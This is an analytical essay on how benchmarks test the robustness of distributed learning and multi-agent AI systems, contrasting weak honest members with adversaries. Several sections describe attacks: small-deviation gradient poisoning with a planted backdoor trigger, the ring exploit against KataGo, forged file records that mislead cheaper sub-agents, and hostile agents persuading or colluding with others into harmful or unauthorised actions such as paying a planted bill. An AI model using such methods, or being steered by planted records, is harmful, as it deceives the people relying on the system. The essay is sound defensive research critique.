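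In distributed learning, defences at first looked strong because researchers tested them against crude corruption. One test in *Phocas* (2018) replaced 6 of 20 gradients with random noise. Averaging failed, but Krum and a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values before averaging, converged only slightly more slowly than the best method. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) replaced 6 of 20 gradients with the sum of the honest ones multiplied by −10²⁰. Krum took longer than the best methods but reached the same accuracy.

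*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far corrupt workers can deviate and still look honest. Workers send updated parameters to a server. Honest workers have different data, so their values for each parameter vary slightly, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The corrupt workers estimate μ and σ from their own data and all send μ + zσ, with z small enough to stay within the honest spread.

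Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie further from the mean than the corrupt value, in the same direction. The corrupt value then becomes the median, and a trimmed mean that keeps the values closest to the median will include it. In a normal distribution, about 96% of values, or 48 in 50, lie below μ + 1.75σ, so the attacker can set z to 1.75.

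Krum is vulnerable to the same values for a different reason. In a model with a million parameters, even the best honest worker has some values far from the mean, which add to its distance from the others. The corrupt workers' values are all slightly off but never far off, so their total distance can be smaller.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classifies small colour images from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten categories. About a fifth of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 59.6%.

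| How the server combines the parameters | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan (Krum, then a trimmed mean) | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

These must be relative falls, since accuracy could not drop by 66 points from 59.6%. Krum's final accuracy was therefore about 20%.

All three defences did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. When a fifth of the workers shift a value by σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ, but a server that selects a corrupt worker's parameters takes on the whole shift. Averaging is still unsafe, because one corrupt worker can control the average. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could assign one corrupt worker to attack averaging and use the rest for small deviations.

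They also used small deviations to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal. With 12 of 51 workers corrupt, a network that reads handwritten digits learned to classify any image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. It did this at least 99.9% of the time under all three defences, and its accuracy on normal digits fell by less than one percentage point. A benchmark that measures harm as a drop in accuracy would have missed this attack almost entirely.

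These figures describe the defences of 2019. Research on such rules continues, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) studies a variant of Krum.

### A poor player that beats a superhuman one

An adversary can defeat a strong system without being good at the system's task. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this for the board game Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's neural network, so it learned to exploit that one opponent's weaknesses instead of learning to play well.

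The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

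A researcher who ranked possible adversaries by how well they play Go would have put this one near the bottom, since it loses to amateurs. But its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own, all of it devoted to learning to beat KataGo. An honest beginner also loses to amateurs but, without such training, would almost certainly lose to KataGo too. Low skill at the task therefore shows little about how dangerous an agent is unless one also knows what it was trying to do.

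The adversary's history also shows how an attack can adapt. An early version tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too soon and ending the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and that version then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and the new adversary discovered the ring. KataGo's developers then started a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The adversary won none of 50 games against a later network, but after more training it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply.

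Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three further defences:

- More training on ring positions produced a version of KataGo that never lost to the original adversary. Once they had retrained the adversary, it won 92% of games.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat nearly all of its earlier attackers. A new variant of the ring attack won 90% of games against it, using 26% of the computing that went into the defence. Another variant won 81% with under 5%, but did worse when the program searched more.
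- A different type of neural network, a vision transformer, was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

The defences stopped the attacks they were built for, and the program produced by the nine rounds was harder to exploit when it searched deeply. But none of the three defences withstood a newly trained adversary. A test against a fixed set of old attacks would have made the first defence look completely successful.

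### Counting faults by kind

If attacks are harder to withstand than mistakes, a designer might want to count the two separately. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers began doing this in the 1980s because the classical Byzantine bound treats every fault as the worst possible kind. Under that bound, four, five or six processors can survive only one fault, although six can survive more crashes than four.

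Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, divide faults into three classes and give the bound

N > 2a + 2s + b + r.

N is the number of processors. The other terms are as follows:

- a is the number of asymmetric malicious faults, in which a processor sends different wrong values to different recipients.
- s is the number of symmetric malicious faults, in which a processor sends every recipient the same wrong value.
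- b is the number of nonmalicious faults, in which a value is missing or so visibly corrupt that every recipient can reject it.
- r depends on the algorithm. In theirs it is the number of rounds in which processors relay what they have heard, and it must be at least a.

The coefficients reflect how many processors each type of fault uses up. A visibly corrupt value uses up one, because the other processors discard it before they vote. A plausible wrong value uses up two, the faulty processor and a good one to cancel its vote. An asymmetric fault uses up a third processor, because it requires another round of relaying. If all the faults are asymmetric and r equals a, the bound becomes N > 3a, which is Lamport and colleagues' result.

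Thambidurai and Park's algorithm did not achieve their bound. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, tried to verify the algorithm by computer and found that it could fail with five processors and two faults. In their counterexample, the processor that starts the exchange sends a corrupt value. Three good processors correctly report an error, but the fifth processor, which is Byzantine, sends each of them a different made-up value. The algorithm discards error reports before the vote, so each good processor is left with only the made-up value it received, and they disagree.

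A rule that made sense for mistakes had let a single attacker control the result, but only when a mistake and an attack happened together, so testing the two separately could have missed the flaw. Lincoln and Rushby's corrected algorithm distinguishes a corrupt value from an honest report of a corrupt value, and it achieves the bound. With six processors and one round of relaying, it can survive an asymmetric fault together with either one symmetric fault or two nonmalicious faults. The classical algorithm is guaranteed to survive only one fault of any kind.

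Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh (1994), in *Reaching approximate agreement with mixed-mode faults*, considered systems whose processors need to reach only similar values, not identical ones. Lee and colleagues based SAC's filtering step partly on that work. Azadmanesh and Kieckhafer (2000), in *Exploiting omissive faults in synchronous approximate agreement*, split both malicious classes by whether the faulty processor omits values or sends wrong ones, making five classes in all.

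These models call a fault "nonmalicious" when the message is visibly corrupt, regardless of the sender's intent. Suppose an honest agent wrongly tells all six of its neighbours that the total discount is 30%. If a wrong answer counts as a fault at all, this one is symmetric malicious because the message looks valid. A saboteur that sends everyone the same wrong answer belongs to the same class. Lincoln and Rushby renamed the classes arbitrary, symmetric and manifest, partly because they found the "anthropomorphism" of a term like "malicious faults" unhelpful. Weak language models often produce fluent, plausible errors, and their good intentions do not justify counting those errors as nonmalicious faults, which require less redundancy to tolerate.

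### Which way the bias runs

Benchmarks that use weak honest agents in place of adversarial ones usually understate the harm of an attack. Suppose an adversarial agent has the same position in the group as the weak agent, can run the same weak model and aims to do as much damage as possible. It could send that model's answers, and the system couldn't tell the difference. Its best attack must therefore do at least as much harm as the weak agent does, and it could do more by choosing its errors, lying about its confidence or working with accomplices.

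This argument applies to the most damaging adversary. A real one may do less damage, for example because it needs to avoid notice, and the benchmark can then overstate the harm. In the split-vote example, an adversarial agent does more harm than the weak agent only if it gets more than 40% of the split questions wrong. If it sabotages only a quarter of them, the group loses 5% of all questions, compared with 8% with the weak agent. The comparison could still mislead if the sabotaged questions are the most important ones, because a count of wrong answers weights all questions equally.

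An adversary may also be ineffective, which may explain why groups using CP-WBFT did better when Lee and colleagues replaced weak honest agents with adversarial ones. Similarly, a server that uses Krum will reject a very large reversed gradient but may accept an honest gradient that is slightly wrong.

The benchmark can also make its weak agents unrealistically harmful. Zheng and colleagues made up to six of the seven agents weak and chose questions that the weak agents tended to get wrong. An intruder who controls one agent and faces ordinary questions could do less damage than six copies of a weak model that repeat the same error.

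## When is a weak model the right thing to test?

A weak honest agent is the right test subject when the claim is about weak honest agents, though it is a poor substitute for a saboteur. An operator may want to know whether a system still works when some of its members are less capable than others, or whether an outsider could defeat it by deceiving its least capable member. In both cases the weakness is part of the system being studied, so the weak model is not a substitute for anything else.

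Such systems exist because cheap models save money. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the main agent, or orchestrator, can hand a task to a sub-agent that works separately and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists lower costs among the benefits, since sub-agents can run on cheaper models such as Haiku. OpenAI also recommends a cheaper model for sub-agents in its assistant, Codex, when they mostly read and summarise. The cheap model may then be the only part of the system that sees the original files.

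### A forged record in a file store

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested what happens when someone plants a forgery in those files. They wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed the "Velra compact", so that no model could know the answers beforehand. For each fact, the system had to search a store of files and choose between two names. A genuine record with the right answer stayed in the store throughout. The forged record supported the wrong name, but a careful reader could notice two flaws. Its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the accession line (a catalogue reference) that every genuine record had.

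The orchestrator either searched the store itself or relied on a sub-agent's report. In Claude Code, Opus 5 delegated to Haiku 4.5, and Wang and Mannby removed the orchestrator's own file tools to ensure that it did. Codex has no setting that enforces delegation, so GPT-5.6-sol followed an instruction in the prompt to delegate to GPT-5.6-terra. They also wrote a reference harness, a 200-line program for running agents, to try other pairs of models. They counted a run as a failure if the system gave the forged answer to a question that it had answered correctly without the forgery.

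The forgeries came in several kinds:

- Correction: a notice that someone has amended the earlier record.
- Clean correction: the same notice without the two flaws.
- Gloss: a signed note in which a senior archivist claims that people have misread the record.
- Volume: several sources that repeat the false answer.
- Stacked: a correction, a gloss and repeated sources together, as five documents in a store of 35 files.

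Wang and Mannby also tried a direct instruction to any automated reader, which failed everywhere they tested it. The table gives the number of failures in every other arm. A same-tier sub-agent runs on the orchestrator's own model, and a dash marks an arm they did not run.

| System | Forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Weaker sub-agent | Same-tier sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
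| Claude Code | Correction | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Clean correction | 175/180 | – | 173/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Gloss | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Stacked | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex | Correction | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Clean correction | 180/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Gloss | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex | Stacked | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
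| Codex | Volume | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Reference | Stacked | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Reference | Volume | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

In Claude Code, Opus 5 failed against the stacked forgery once when it read the files itself, 75 times when Haiku read them, and never when a second copy of Opus 5 read them. The pattern was the same for the volume forgery in the reference harness, with failure rates of 0%, 61% and 2%, respectively.

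The attacker in this experiment is whoever wrote the forged file, and the weak agent is the victim. Because the hostile intent and the weakness belong to different parties, the experimenters can vary each separately. They can give the same forgery to a stronger agent, or give the same weak agent a store with no forgery in it. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the weak model was itself the "attacker", so replacing it with a stronger model would also have removed the "attack".

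### What the controls exclude

A weaker sub-agent might cause failures just by garbling the right answer when it summarises. Wang and Mannby checked this by repeating the delegation with a clean store, and found no failures in 180 runs of either product. The weaker sub-agent therefore caused failures only when the store contained a forgery.

It could also be that a forgery becomes more convincing whenever it arrives second-hand, however capable the reader. The same-tier runs count against this, since they produced almost no failures. Write F(reader, store) for the failure rate with a given sub-agent and a given store. The extra exposure to attack that comes from using a weak reader is

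[F(weak, forged) − F(weak, clean)] − [F(strong, forged) − F(strong, clean)].

For the stacked forgery in Claude Code, the first bracket is 42% − 0%. The second bracket must be about zero, because the strong reader did not fail even with the forgery present. The weak reader therefore added about 42 percentage points.

A third control, the matched brief, tests whether sub-agents fail because the orchestrator gives them a vaguer question. An orchestrator working alone has to choose between two names, but when it delegates, it writes its own brief, which usually asks the sub-agent to summarise what the store says. The control instead gives the sub-agent the original question word for word. Wang and Mannby could run it only in the reference harness, and they describe it without reporting its result. The same-tier runs partly fill this gap, because strong sub-agents also worked from the orchestrator's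 brief and rarely failed. However, a vague brief might harm only weak sub-agents, which the same-tier runs could not detect.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that the weakest agent defines the safety of the whole system. Their results support something narrower.

Wang and Mannby emphasise that orchestrators reading alone failed only twice in 1,080 runs, but this total covers only four rows of the table. Codex, reading alone, adopted the ordinary correction in 172 of 180 runs. Across all nine rows where the forgery had detectable flaws, orchestrators reading alone failed in 331 of 1,980 runs, or 17%. The clean correction fooled them nearly every time, but it is hard to call that a mistake when nothing in the notice looked wrong. A cheap reader adds risk only when the strong model would catch a forgery that the cheap one would miss. Wang and Mannby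 recognise this limit and say they designed their forgeries so that only careful readers would detect them.

With the gloss, the whole system failed nearly as often as the weak reader alone, at 20 against 22 in Claude Code and 44 against 58 in Codex. With the stacked forgery, Haiku alone failed 136 times and the system that relied on it failed 75 times, so the orchestrator must have rejected many bad reports. The system's failures overlapped with Haiku's no more than chance would predict. Of the 136 facts that Haiku got wrong alone, the system got 57 wrong (136 × 75/180 ≈ 57). Some of this mismatch is noise, because two runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. Testing the weak model alone can show an operator that a system is exposed, but it won't show which facts the system will get wrong.

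It is also unclear which agent counts as the weakest. These are the results for the pairs in the reference harness:

| Orchestrator | Sub-agent | Failures out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
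| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

Wang and Mannby say that failures rise steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, but they give no separate measure of weakness. The sub-agent with the most failures, gpt-oss-20b, is a 2025 reasoning model, and it would be odd to call it generally weaker than GPT-3.5-turbo. In a separate simulation with 18 models and no files to search, the usual order was almost reversed. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a forged document's claim every time, while Llama 3.3 70B adopted it 5% of the time. When another agent simply asserted the false claim, the two stronger models never adopted it, while Llama adopted it 13% of the time. An operator therefore can't identify the most vulnerable member by choosing the model that is cheapest or scores lowest on general benchmarks.

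How a report is delivered also affects whether models adopt it. Wang and Mannby presented the same forged text either as a sub-agent's result or as a message from a peer. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a peer message. The second sample is small, but the gap is still large enough to matter, and it means that part of the harm comes from the trust orchestrators place in their own sub-agents.

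In the simulated setting, an orchestrator may have only that trust to rely on. Five models that combined other agents' reports repeated a deceived agent's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they could see the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials. The models repeated the error because they lacked access to the evidence, and a better model in the same position would probably not do much better.

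Sub-agents' summaries also omit warnings. In the stacked runs of Claude Code, the orchestrator noticed the forgery's missing provenance all 180 times when it read the file itself, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. The system failed in 22% of runs where the report included the warning (21 of 96) and 64% of runs where it did not (54 of 84). The omission may explain the difference, but the reports were not randomised and could have differed in other ways. For the gloss, the failure rates were 7% with the warning and 13% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

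Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes the orchestrator's opportunity to verify. In the stacked runs, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this an untested hypothesis because delegation changes both what the orchestrator reads and how many turns it takes. Another problem is that the orchestrator in Claude Code had lost its file tools, so it could not have opened the record to check it. An orchestrator in ordinary use keeps those tools and might do better. Wang and Mannby report that the attack did not carry over to a code repository, where one search can check a claim. In a smaller test, a verifier told only that the store might be unreliable cut failures from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

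Weak sub-agents are less of a default than Wang and Mannby describe. Claude Code's built-in search agent used to always run on Haiku, but Anthropic changed it to normally use the same model as the main conversation. Sub-agents that users define also use that model unless the user or the orchestrator chooses another. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* guide, Codex could choose a small model for quick scans by itself. In the current version, sub-agents inherit the main agent's model unless someone sets a different one. The risk falls mainly on operators who choose a weaker model for the sub-agent to save money, and they should test the model they use. Few people would now pair Opus 4.6 with GPT-3.5-turbo, so that pair's 118 failures matter less to these operators than the results for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6-terra.

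### Honest groups of unequal strength

Testing a claim about reliability doesn't require an attacker. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three honest agents debate questions for two rounds and then vote. The study used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which on their own answered 83%, 56% and 34% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers drew 100 questions for each task and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

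They compared the vote after the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. The table gives the change in percentage points for six of their ten groups.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
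| 1 of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate made all ten groups worse on CommonsenseQA and seven worse on MMLU, but it helped six on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, since the standard errors of the scores are mostly between one and four points.

If a benchmark had labelled the Mistral agent in the group with two Llamas "malicious", it would have reported that an attack during the debate lowered the group's CommonsenseQA score by about 8 points. But three Llamas lost 4.4 points with no weaker member present, so roughly half of the reported drop would have come from letting these models debate, and the other half from an agent that was trying to help.

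Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not noticeably reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

Stronger models have a similar difficulty. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models of different strengths in a team and let them discuss 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always follows a member with the right answer, if it has one. Compared with their best single member, the teams did only slightly worse on four benchmarks, but on MATH-500 they scored 63.0% against 73.5%. In a different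 test, in which teams ranked items for survival after a disaster, one member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. Pappu and colleagues think that a habit of compromise explains both results, because a team that averages everyone's views dilutes the influence of both experts and saboteurs. If so, how well a team tolerates weak members may not predict how well it resists hostile ones.

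### Groups that fail with no adversary

Some groups fail even when their members are equally capable and have nothing to disagree about. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers, but the agreement was valid only if one of them had started with the chosen number. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without an adversary ended in a valid agreement. Groups running the larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Most failures came from running out of time.

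Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 75.4% of runs with a prompt stating that everyone was honest, but in only 59.1% with a warning that some agents might be malicious, although none were. Researchers who included this warning only in runs with an attacker would wrongly attribute its effect, a drop of about 16 percentage points, to the attacker. Real adversaries also had an effect, since adding even one to a group of eight honest agents made agreement much rarer.

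A defence can also appear to stop an attack when it is fixing something else. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B a similar task and added a filter that removes the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent sees them. The filter raised the rate of agreement from 30% to 100% with two adversarial agents present, and from 60% to 100% with none. It leaves each agent with a few numbers from the middle of the range, which makes it easier for any group to converge. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the 40-point gain without an adversary is a reason not to credit the whole 70-point gain to resisting attack.

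*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which each of four agents sends a one-word message and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each earns 10. An agent that chooses the hare earns 3, and one that chooses the stag while anyone else chooses the hare earns nothing. With no adversary, all four chose the stag in 77% of rounds.

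That rate fell to 5%, still with no adversary, when the agents learned that each could see messages only from its two neighbours, and to 0% when they learned that all messages passed through a hub. When El Mir and colleagues restricted the messages in the same ways without telling the agents, cooperation was 100% with neighbours only and 80% with the hub. They conclude that knowing about the hidden messages lowers cooperation, although they also removed the number of players from the prompt in these runs, which may have contributed to the difference.

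They then added an adversarial agent that promises to hunt the stag but always chooses the hare. This makes full cooperation impossible, so the useful measure is how often the other agents choose the stag. They chose it 50% of the time when everyone could see every message. In the hub network, they chose it 13% of the time when the adversary was the hub and 28% when it was not. El Mir and colleagues take this as evidence that the hub network compounds the damage an adversary does. However, agents in the hub network chose the stag only 24% of the time even without an adversary. If the prompts were otherwise the same, an adversary at the hub lowered cooperation by about 11 points, and an adversary elsewhere in the network did not lower it.

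## What changes when a model is told or trained to be hostile?

Telling or training a model to be hostile gives it the goal of making the system fail, which a model that is merely weaker lacks. The hostile model may still be a poor adversary if it refuses the role, plays it badly, or is too damaged by its training to do anything well. Any of these can make a group of agents look more robust than it is.

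### What a hostile agent can add

A hostile agent can persuade other agents to cause harm. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduces BAD-ACTS, a benchmark with five simulated settings, including a travel agency, a software company and a financial newspaper. A prompt tells one agent to keep doing its job while getting another agent to carry out one of 238 harmful actions. The adversary runs on the same model as the other agents. It has to act through them because the benchmark excludes cases where it could perform the action itself. In one run, the travel agency's recommendation agent got the messaging agent to write to a film star in the name of a former US president.

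A program checks the agents' messages and tool calls for the target action. It agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 100 runs. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time with Qwen3 and 82% of the time with Llama 70B, with six other models in between. These rates overstate how often a single adversary succeeds, because each agent takes a turn as the adversary and an attack counts as successful if any of them achieves the action. For example, if six agents each had an independent 30% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The most effective adversaries were the planners and managers, which normally give the other agents orders.

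Hostile agents can also coordinate. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents debate a question for one round, then had an orchestrator read their responses and give the final answer. They replaced up to three agents' prompts with hostile ones. The table shows the share of questions the system got wrong under attack, counting only those it had answered correctly without one.

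| Hostile agents out of five | All push the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer | Each tells different agents different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% | – |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% | – |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% | 5.66% |

The percentages in the bottom row match 15, 6 and 3 questions out of 53, so GPT-4o seems to have answered only about half of the 100 questions correctly without an attack. A lone hostile agent has nobody to coordinate with, so the difference of about four questions between the first two columns in the top row gives an idea of the noise. The gap with three hostile agents is larger and probably reflects coordination, at least in part. Similarly, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Among Us* that malicious models that all behaved alike did more damage than a varied set.

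The measure also counts only changes from right to wrong. The debating agents' answers are partly random, so a second run without any attack would probably produce a few such changes too.

Even with three of five agents colluding, the system kept most of its correct answers. A majority vote would usually have produced the colluders' answer, but the orchestrator compares the evidence behind each answer. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In one example, though, both honest agents began with the right answer, the film *Avatar*, and later called the question inconclusive or ambiguous. If the 3.26% excludes such cases, it understates the colluders' influence.

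Discussion among agents can make an attack worse when the agents can act. Liu and colleagues gave one group an office task that allowed only a change of address, and planted an instruction that led the agents to a bill. A single agent read the bill and did not pay it. In the group debate, two of the five agents favoured paying at first, all five did after one round, and the orchestrator then paid the bill.

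### Hostile or just broken?

Some simulated adversaries behave much like incompetent agents. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested systems of four agents in five fields, such as law and healthcare, with ten models. One of its six attacks uses a Byzantine agent, which the paper defines as one that produces "inconsistent, or nonsensical outputs". The paper's description allows for deliberate sabotage, but it also fits incompetent agents, as does Huang and colleagues' description of faulty agents.

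An attack succeeds if the Byzantine agent causes the user's task to fail. In Magentic-One, a framework with a central orchestrator, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. The benchmark has no comparison with a weak honest agent in the same position, so these figures cannot show how much of the damage comes from hostility.

Many tasks would have failed even without an attack. In runs with no attack, Magentic-One made 79% of the necessary tool calls with GPT-4o but only 26% with Llama 3.1 8B. A GPT-4o judge used the logs to decide whether the Byzantine agent had caused a failure. The judge was scored against human labels using F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. It scored 80% for the Byzantine attack and 100% for prompt injection, where a malicious command arrives in the user's request or a tool's output.

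The malicious models in *Among Us* raise the same problem, although here the researchers provide more to go on. Yang and colleagues made malicious versions of Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

- Prompting: a prompt describes the model as harmful and deceitful.
- Steering: a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Fine-tuning: the model learns from examples of wrong or unsafe answers.
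- Reinforcement learning: the model practises with a reversed reward, so that worse answers earn more.

They also tested each version alone. These are its scores, in percent, on four of the ten tests:

| Version | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.1 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 93.6 |
| Prompting | 11.0 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
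| Steering | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 30.3 | 60.4 | 45.9 | 72.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 43.4 | 17.2 | 0.0 |

MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The steered model scored 2.7%, so it either recognised the right answers and avoided them or rarely gave a usable answer. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model scored near zero on eight of the ten tests, and because Yang and colleagues steered it with a vector for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, which is different from wanting to make a group fail.

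Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the steering in debates about requests that a model should decline. The group scored about 48% at every strength from 3 to 4.5, then fell to 17% at 5, the strength they used in their main experiments. This sudden drop looks more like a model that has stopped working than one that has gradually become more hostile, although they describe it as a clear decline with increasing strength.

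The model from reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, since on its own it solved mathematics problems as well as the unmodified model did. Yet when it joined five specialist models in a system that sends each question to one of them, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.6% to 45.9%. Any honest model with its score of 34.8% would have pulled the average down too. If its accuracy was the same on the questions it received, the whole fall would follow from the router sending it about half of them:

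(57.6 − 45.9) / (57.6 − 34.8) ≈ 0.51.

The experiment compares five specialists with the same five plus a malicious model, so it cannot separate the effect of malice from the effect of adding a sixth model of that ability. A fairer comparison would add an honest sixth model of similar ability.

Routing is also where malicious models did the most damage. They lowered average performance by up to 35% with one router and 22% with the other, compared with 5% and 7% in the two methods where models exchange text. A router's models never read each other's answers, so a malicious one cannot persuade the others. It does harm only when the router picks it and it answers badly, and an honest model that gave the same bad answers would do as much harm. In debates, where a hostile model could also persuade others, adding the model trained with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.3%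 to 72.6%.

MADBench has a similar difficulty with unauthorised actions, which occurred in 49% to 74% of runs with hostile agents. In one logged case, the orchestrator saved its answer to a file when the task asked only for an answer, which it could have done without any attack. The measure counts every unauthorised action in the attacked run and does not subtract those that also occur in the clean run, so some of the reported rate may not be due to the attack.

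### When the adversary doesn't play its part

If a model refuses the hostile role and the benchmark records only whether the attack succeeded, the refusal looks like a successful defence. The success rates in BAD-ACTS and MADBench do not distinguish attacks that the honest agents resisted from attacks that the hostile agent never attempted.

In BAD-ACTS, Nöther and colleagues report that attacks tend to succeed less often when they involve impersonation, copyright infringement or offensive text than when they involve harms specific to agents, such as deleting files. They take this as a sign that existing guardrails carry over poorly to agents. But the adversary is the same model as the agents it attacks, with the same guardrails, so attacks may sometimes have failed because the adversary itself refused. The prompts for the software company describe the adversary's task as a security test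 in a simulation, which could make it less likely to refuse there than in the travel agency, where the prompts do not mention a test.

TAMAS does record refusals. Its safety score for an attack starts from

A₁ + 0.5A₂ − 0.5A₃ − A₄,

where A₁ is the percentage of runs with an immediate refusal, A₂ the percentage with a refusal after a first step, A₃ the percentage in which the agents comply but the attack fails, and A₄ the percentage in which it succeeds. The judge doesn't record which agent refused. A hostile agent that declines to attack can therefore raise the system's safety score, just as an honest agent does when it rejects a malicious request.

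This probably had little effect on most of the scores. When the attack relied on compromised agents, refusals made up at most 8% of runs in nearly every combination of model and framework. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B in the CrewAI framework, where they made up 8% to 24%. Knowing which agents refused would be useful for that combination.

The collusion attack in TAMAS succeeds only if two agents each use a malicious tool. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, both did so in only 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. The low success rate therefore seems to be due more to poor coordination between the accomplices than to resistance from the honest agents.

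Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that used only persuasion. It failed in every field, with every model and in every configuration, and they suggest that current agents are relatively robust to persuasion. BAD-ACTS is evidence against this, because its adversaries also had to influence other agents and succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 68% with Llama 3.1 8B, both of which TAMAS also uses. The tasks differ, but an unwilling or unskilled persuader would explain the failure in TAMAS at least as well as robust targets would.

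The hostile prompt in *Among Us* also seems not to have worked very well. The model scored higher with the prompt than without it on five of the ten tests, including TruthfulQA. The prompt calls for wrong answers only "from time to time", so the small effect is not too surprising. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should move beyond prompting to training and steering. Their results support this for their own prompt, but a more demanding one might have lowered the scores more.

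Some failures result from a lack of ability. An agent that has to pick its own wrong answer must know the right one to be sure of avoiding it. In the MADBench example about *Avatar*, one of the hostile agents started by proposing *Avatar*. If GPT-4o knows the answer to only about half the questions, it will sometimes give the right answer by accident. Agents that share a fixed wrong target don't have this problem, which may be another reason collusion did more damage.

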